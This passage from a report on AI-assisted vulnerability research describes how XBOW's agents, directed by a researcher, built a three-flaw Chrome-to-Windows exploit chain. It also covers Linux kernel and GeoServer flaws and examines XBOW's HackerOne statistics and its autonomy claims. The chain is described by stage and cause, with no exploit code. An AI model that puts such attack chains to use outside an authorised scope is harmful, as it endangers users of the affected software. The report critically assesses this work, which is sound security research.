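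The high score for the SCTP flaw is slightly better supported. An SCTP connection can use several network addresses at once. NVD's *CVE-2026-74588 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, explains that the kernel could move a piece of data from one address's list to another's without updating the data's record of which address it belonged to. If the connection later dropped the old address, the record pointed to freed memory. A network message can make the connection drop the address, so a remote attack is at least conceivable. But Halo Security's *Linux Kernel SCTP Use-After-Free Vulnerability* notes that a machine is exposed only if it runs a program that uses SCTP and is reachable by outsiders. As with X.25, XBOW's label and the score describe different attackers.

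Scores can also be too low. Alsawaf's example is Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that turned out to matter in practice even though it scored only 7.8. Seven of XBOW's kernel entries have the same score, which doesn't distinguish a flaw that threatens most Linux machines from one that affects only owners of a particular sound device.

### Three flaws in Chrome

Chrome runs a web page's code inside two nested sandboxes. The inner one confines the effects of bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, to a reserved area of memory. The outer one uses the operating system to isolate the renderer, the process that displays the page, from the rest of the computer. XBOW's attack needed three flaws to get from a web page to the computer, so security researchers call it a full chain.

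The first flaw was in V8. JavaScript normally stops a page from accessing memory directly, and this flaw let the attacker do so, though still inside the inner sandbox. The second was in the code that displays animated WebP images, and it let the attacker escape the inner sandbox. The third was in Crashpad, which handles crashes and runs outside the outer sandbox. It let the attacker run code on Windows itself, and the victim only had to load a page.

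In each of the causes Dolan-Gavitt gives, part of Chrome relied on something staying the same when it might not. V8 treated a number that could change as if it were fixed. The image code combined previously saved measurements with image data that had since changed. Crashpad assumed that the renderer had been frozen while it was being examined.

The image flaw still has no confirmed CVE. *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), a Chinese version of XBOW's press release published by Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社), lists it as CVE-2026-85045, but according to The Hacker News that number belongs to the V8 flaw. XBOW's list also includes CVE-2026-79216, a buffer overflow in Blink, the part of Chrome that lays out pages. Dolan-Gavitt attributes the image flaw to Blink, so this may be its CVE, but no source confirms it.

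XBOW demonstrated the attack in Chrome Beta, which Google offers to people who want to try new features early. The regular release, called stable, contained at least some of the same flaws. Google fixed Crashpad in the stable release of 25 August and V8 in that of 3 September. During those nine days, stable users still had the V8 flaw, but the Crashpad fix already blocked the last step of the attack.

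XBOW's press release says that the flaws affected about a billion people using Chrome on Windows. That is probably a fair count of the people running the vulnerable code, but XBOW has not publicly demonstrated that the complete attack worked on the stable release in early August. XBOW says that nobody used the flaws against Chrome users.

### Six days, $40,000 and one researcher

XBOW built the chain between 2 and 7 August 2026, using agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. Google reproduced the attack and paid XBOW $250,000, the first full-chain award under rules introduced that April.

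The Hacker News reports that one person, Dolan-Gavitt, built the winning chain with the agents, and the press release also mentions a single researcher. But Dolan-Gavitt's own post says "XBOW researchers" directed the work. Most likely, one person did the hands-on work with some help from colleagues, though XBOW doesn't say how much.

The work had five parts: searching broadly for flaws, attacking V8, escaping each of the two sandboxes, and joining the pieces. The agents read the source code, tested ideas and wrote the first drafts of the exploit. People chose where to look, challenged the agents' results, redirected unproductive searches and decided which flaws to combine.

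XBOW also prepared backups for parts of the chain. It turned out that Google already knew about one flaw in an earlier version, which could have caused the submission to fail. Because the stages were interchangeable, XBOW could replace that flaw without rebuilding the rest.

Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a full chain took a team of four about six to nine months. That is 24 to 36 months of work for one person, compared with less than a week. But the six days don't include a lot of preparation. XBOW set itself the challenge at a staff meeting in January, and its first submission took two months. By August the team knew Chrome well and had practised the whole process at least once. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* reports that another AI-assisted chain took three months of part-time work.

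XBOW calculated from its usage logs that the model cost about $40,000 during those six days. That figure doesn't include salaries or the earlier submission. The award was more than six times the model bill, so a second or third chain could be very profitable for a team that had already done the preparation. It could also be profitable for criminals if they had people with comparable skills.

### From May to August

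In May, XBOW's autonomous system couldn't leak a memory address from a normal installation of Exim. Three months later, a researcher working with a group of agents broke through every layer of Chrome in about the same amount of time. Better models probably helped, but too many other things changed to say how much.

XBOW names GPT-5.6 Sol for the Chrome work but doesn't say which model XBOW Native used in the Exim contest. Chrome has more barriers than Exim, but it runs whatever JavaScript an attacker puts on a page, which gives the attacker fine control over memory. An attacker can influence Exim only through the mail commands it accepts. The contestants in May also had to use one flaw that wrote only a single character, while the Chrome team could search for suitable flaws and drop the ones that didn't work.

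Human involvement changed the most. The Chrome work most closely resembles the researcher's side of the Exim contest, where an expert also directed a model, though that expert was new to both the target and this way of working. In May, the same researcher concluded that language models alone weren't "quite ready" to write exploits for real-world software. The Chrome chain doesn't test that conclusion, because a person directed the agents throughout.

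## How autonomous the finds were and how far they reach

XBOW describes its product as "fully autonomous" and says it needs no human input. Attacking a system and reporting the result involves choosing a target, finding a flaw, confirming that it is real, building an exploit and writing to whoever can fix it. XBOW's agents have done some of these steps alone, but people helped with others, and which steps they helped with varied from case to case.

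### Who did which step

Software chose most of the targets on HackerOne, while people chose where to look in Chrome. HackerOne hosts hundreds of thousands of possible targets, so XBOW built a system to rank them. Language models and some manual work turned each programme's rules into a list of sites that XBOW was allowed to attack. The system then scored the sites on features such as login forms, protective filters and the number of pages it could reach. It also compared text and screenshots to recognise copies of the same site, so that the agents didn't keep finding the same flaw. Target selection occasionally went wrong, and one programme removed XBOW because it didn't allow automatic scanners.

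The agents did much of the searching in all the main cases, but with very different amounts of information. XBOW gave them the source code (white-box testing) for the early open-source projects it wrote about. It moved to HackerOne after people asked how the agents would perform without the code. Such black-box testing is closer to what an outside attacker faces. The distinction is less sharp for popular software, because the code may have been in a language model's training data. The agent that attacked Chef Automate was testing a live target, but its model had memorized an access token from public repositories.

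XBOW says its agent found and exploited the Bing flaws without human help. The agents have achieved less on their own with memory errors. XBOW Native never completed an exploit for a normal installation of Exim, and a researcher directed the agents that attacked Chrome.

News coverage has sometimes blurred how autonomous the finds were. Antipov (2026) reported the Chrome attack under the headline *ИИ XBOW самостоятельно собрал цепочку взлома Chrome и Windows*, which credits XBOW's AI with building it on its own, but ended the article by warning that the research doesn't prove the AI worked without people.

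XBOW's security team read every HackerOne report before submitting it, to comply with the platform's policy on automated tools. In the TiTiler and Chef Automate cases, staff also identified which software contained the flaw. That matters to the software's other users, because a report about one company's server would have protected only that company.

It is harder to tell how much XBOW's agents did on their own to find the 14 flaws in SAP's business software. XBOW presents these flaws as a collaboration with Onapsis, a security firm that specialises in SAP. Onapsis could have chosen the components to attack, provided a working SAP system, checked the agents' results or found some of the flaws itself.

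### How validators work

Agents that test thousands of sites can produce many false alarms, and somebody has to read each one. XBOW uses its validators to filter these out beforehand.

Suppose an agent reports that a page will run a script hidden in a link. The validator opens the link in a headless browser, which is a real browser that a program controls without displaying a window, and checks whether the script runs. If the page shows the script as harmless text, the check fails, however persuasive the agent's explanation was.

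XBOW uses a language model for some other checks. These are probably less reliable, because a model can accept another model's bad argument.

Some flaws have no simple test. To confirm the Spree Commerce flaws, a validator would need some information about the shop's rules, or would at least have to compare what different customers could see. Validators can also reject real flaws, as XBOW's nearly did at Bing.

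### The HackerOne results

In June 2025 XBOW reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking and published its results there. It had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. The outcome counts it gave add up to 1,044, and the shares below use that total.

| Outcome | Meaning | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The programme fixed the flaw | 130 | 12.5% |
| Triaged | The programme accepted the report but had not fixed the flaw | 303 | 29.0% |
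| New | Nobody had assessed the report yet | 33 | 3.2% |
| Pending | The programme's review was not finished | 125 | 12.0% |
| Duplicate | Somebody had already reported the flaw | 208 | 19.9% |
| Informative | The programme saw no need to act | 209 | 20.0% |
| Not applicable | The report was invalid or outside the rules | 36 | 3.4% |

XBOW also states that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners", but its own figures contradict this. The owners had fixed or accepted 433 reports, or 41%. Duplicates should probably count as real flaws too, since the agents found them even though someone else had reported them first. Including them raises the share to 61%. Another 15% had no decision yet, so the fairest measure may be the share of the 886 decided reports. Of those, 72% were accepted or duplicates and 28% were informative or not applicable.

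The 28% is probably too high as an estimate of false alarms. XBOW explains that many of the informative reports went to programmes that excluded flaws in other companies' software or certain kinds of flaw, such as cache poisoning (getting a site to store a harmful response and serve it to other visitors). Those flaws can still be real. XBOW's staff also closed most of the not-applicable reports. But reading the rules is part of choosing a target, so many of these reports still reflect a mistake by XBOW.

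The severity figures have a similar problem. XBOW says that programme owners rated its reports from the previous 90 days as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low, a total of 885. But subtracting the informative and not-applicable reports from everything XBOW had ever submitted leaves at most 815, so at least 70 of the ratings must belong to reports that led to no action.

XBOW adds that about 45% of its findings were "still awaiting resolution", which it takes as a sign of their volume and impact. The triaged, new and pending reports together make up about that share. But XBOW says most of the triaged reports went to programmes that acknowledged the flaw and took no further action, so many of the flaws counted as awaiting resolution may have had no fix planned.

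It's hard to say how good the agents were by themselves, because XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submission and the company doesn't say how many they rejected. If they rejected very few, the agents and validators deserve nearly all the credit, but if they rejected half, the validators were letting through a lot of bad reports.

First place in the ranking is weaker evidence of skill than it sounds, because XBOW can scan thousands of web applications at the same time, which no human competitor can do. The ranking shows that XBOW could find acceptable flaws in large numbers, which is valuable to companies with many websites, but not that an agent would beat a top human tester on any one site.

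### Widely used, severe or exploited

The flaws XBOW found in Chrome, Linux, Exim and Bing are evidence that its finds reach far beyond small web projects. But not every flaw in popular software is dangerous, and attackers may never try to exploit some of those that are.

XBOW's list includes two flaws, scored 9.8 and 9.5, in Crayfish, a little-known set of services for digital archives. The Linux kernel runs on a vast number of machines, but one of XBOW's kernel flaws scores 5.5 and concerns a particular RME audio device.

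The best evidence of real attacks concerns GeoServer, an open-source server for sharing and editing geographic data. XBOW lists two XML external entity flaws affecting GeoServer. One of them, CVE-2025-30220, is in GeoTools, a library that GeoServer uses, and arises when the library handles schemas, which describe what an XML document may contain. The flaw can also affect GeoNetwork, another geographic data product. The flaw's score of 9.9 is the highest on the list.

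CVE-2025-58360 is a flaw in the GeoServer feature that draws a map on request. It scores 8.2, lower than 25 other entries. GeoServer accepted map requests as XML without properly restricting external entities, so an attacker could read the server's files without an account. According to MITRE's *GeoServer is vulnerable to an Unauthenticated XML External Entities (XXE) attack* (2025), the flaw seriously threatens confidential data but doesn't let an attacker change anything. Versions 2.25.6, 2.26.3 and 2.27.0 fix it.

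On 11 December 2025, 16 days after the record for CVE-2025-58360 was published, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It also judged that attackers could automate the attack. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *GeoServer security advisory (AV25-789)* (2025), first issued on 28 November, warned that an exploit reportedly existed "in the wild".

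SecurityWeek notes that CISA gave no details of the attacks, so their scale is unclear. But GCVE includes data from decoy servers that were still recording attempted attacks on 19 October 2026, nearly 11 months after the flaw became public.

If there were victims, many of them could probably have updated in time. SecurityWeek links the fix to GeoServer 2.28.1, which was announced the day the CVE record came out, but MITRE's record lists fixed versions from older release series. The fix was therefore probably available before the announcement, when users had no particular reason to update quickly.

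The other XBOW flaws with known exploitation attempts show a wide range of delays:

| Flaw | Public notice | Earliest sign of exploitation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoServer, CVE-2025-58360 | 25 November 2025 | 28 November 2025 | 3 days |
| Akamai CloudTest | Around the start of July 2025 | 16 July 2025 | About two weeks |
| Chef Automate | 29 September 2025 | 27 October 2025 | 4 weeks |
| Scoold | 29 October 2024 | 21 July 2025 | Nearly nine months |

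The actual delays may have been shorter, because a monitoring service usually notices attacks on a flaw only after it starts looking for them. The evidence also varies in strength. An attempt against a decoy server, for example, doesn't show that anyone broke into a real one.

In all four cases, the first sign of an attack came after the public notice. This is consistent with attackers learning of the flaws from the disclosure or the patch, although an earlier attack could have gone unnoticed. Disclosure puts users who are slow to update at risk, and that risk may grow if AI finds flaws faster than people install fixes. The public evidence on the Bing and Chrome flaws is more reassuring because no attacks were known when they were disclosed.

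### Failures and commercial interest

The list of 58 flaws doesn't show how often the agents succeed. Finding that many would be much more impressive across 100 products than across 100,000. XBOW mostly writes about its successes, and the HackerOne figures cover the reports it submitted, but not the sites where the agents found nothing or the flaws they missed.

In XBOW's tests of AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 40% of the flaws and the later GPT-5.5 missed 10%, according to CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*. Testers can calculate such a rate only if they know which flaws are present, and nobody knows that for Chrome or the Linux kernel. Agents could miss a far larger share there, since the remaining flaws are ones that skilled people have already overlooked.

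XBOW also has a product to sell, and its HackerOne post ends by offering companies a demonstration. That is a reason to be careful with its broad claims about autonomy or accuracy, such as the claim that owners confirmed every submission, because no vendor had to check them. The individual flaws are less in doubt, since other people had to fix them.

### How much is due to the models

XBOW runs other companies' models inside its own system, as XBOW's *The Rise of Affordable Models* explains. A competitor could rent many of the same models, so it matters how much of XBOW's success comes from its system.

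XBOW's performance depends heavily on the model it uses. When XBOW replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 in its tests, the miss rate fell by three quarters. GPT-5.5 also did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it. XBOW attributes this to GPT-5.5's greater ability to reach a flaw and prove it on a running system, whereas GPT-5 relied more on spotting suspicious patterns in the code. XBOW's *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) describes an "enormous leap" in what the leading models could do in the first half of 2026. Memory errors first appeared on XBOW's list that year.

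Models can also be better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. CyberScoop reports that in XBOW's tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at reasoning about source code but less effective at exploiting the flaws it found. XBOW Native also had difficulty exploiting what it found in Exim.

How models rank depends partly on the budget. XBOW found that xAI's Grok 4.5 gave better value than GPT-5.5 at lower spending, but GPT-5.5 eventually solved slightly more tasks. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, told CyberScoop that cheap models can now overtake expensive ones because users can afford to run them for longer. He said that six months earlier, an open-source model would have got lost on a long task.

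How the agents are organised also matters. CyberScoop describes an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects, in which agents working separately found 21 flaws and agents that shared information found 266. The agents that shared information found nearly 13 times as many flaws while using about four times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic assigned the separate agents to core directories, but the better-organised agents still seem to have found more flaws than the extra tokens alone would explain.

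Other security firms also credit their systems. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle describes combining commercial models with open-source ones trained on Aisle's own expertise. The article reports that this approach finds flaws in well-defended code for a fraction of the cost of brute force with the most advanced models. Aisle, like XBOW, has a commercial interest in this argument.

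Anthropic has successfully attacked comparable targets with its own tools. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) presents five attack chains developed with an unreleased model: code execution in Chrome after one click, an attack on Safari, a bypass of Android's lock screen, a remote attack that stops Windows from working, and remote code execution on Linux that requires no action by the victim. These cover more kinds of system than XBOW's published exploits, so XBOW's software can't be essential for work at this level. However, XBOW attacked Chrome with publicly available models, and its system and staff may have made up for some of the difference between those models and Anthropic's unreleased one.

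Google also builds systems around models, and uses them to repair flaws in Chrome. One agent proposes several fixes for a flaw, and another criticises them and chooses the best. The two repeat this process, which is modelled on human code review, while other agents write tests. Google reasons that finding flaws faster is of limited use unless repairs keep up.

Better models probably explain most of XBOW's progress between 2024 and 2026, given how much difference a single change of model made in its own tests. XBOW's system around the model probably matters more for the HackerOne results, which depended on ranking a huge number of targets and filtering out false alarms. A proper test would give the same model the same targets and budget, with and without that system, and count the confirmed flaws.
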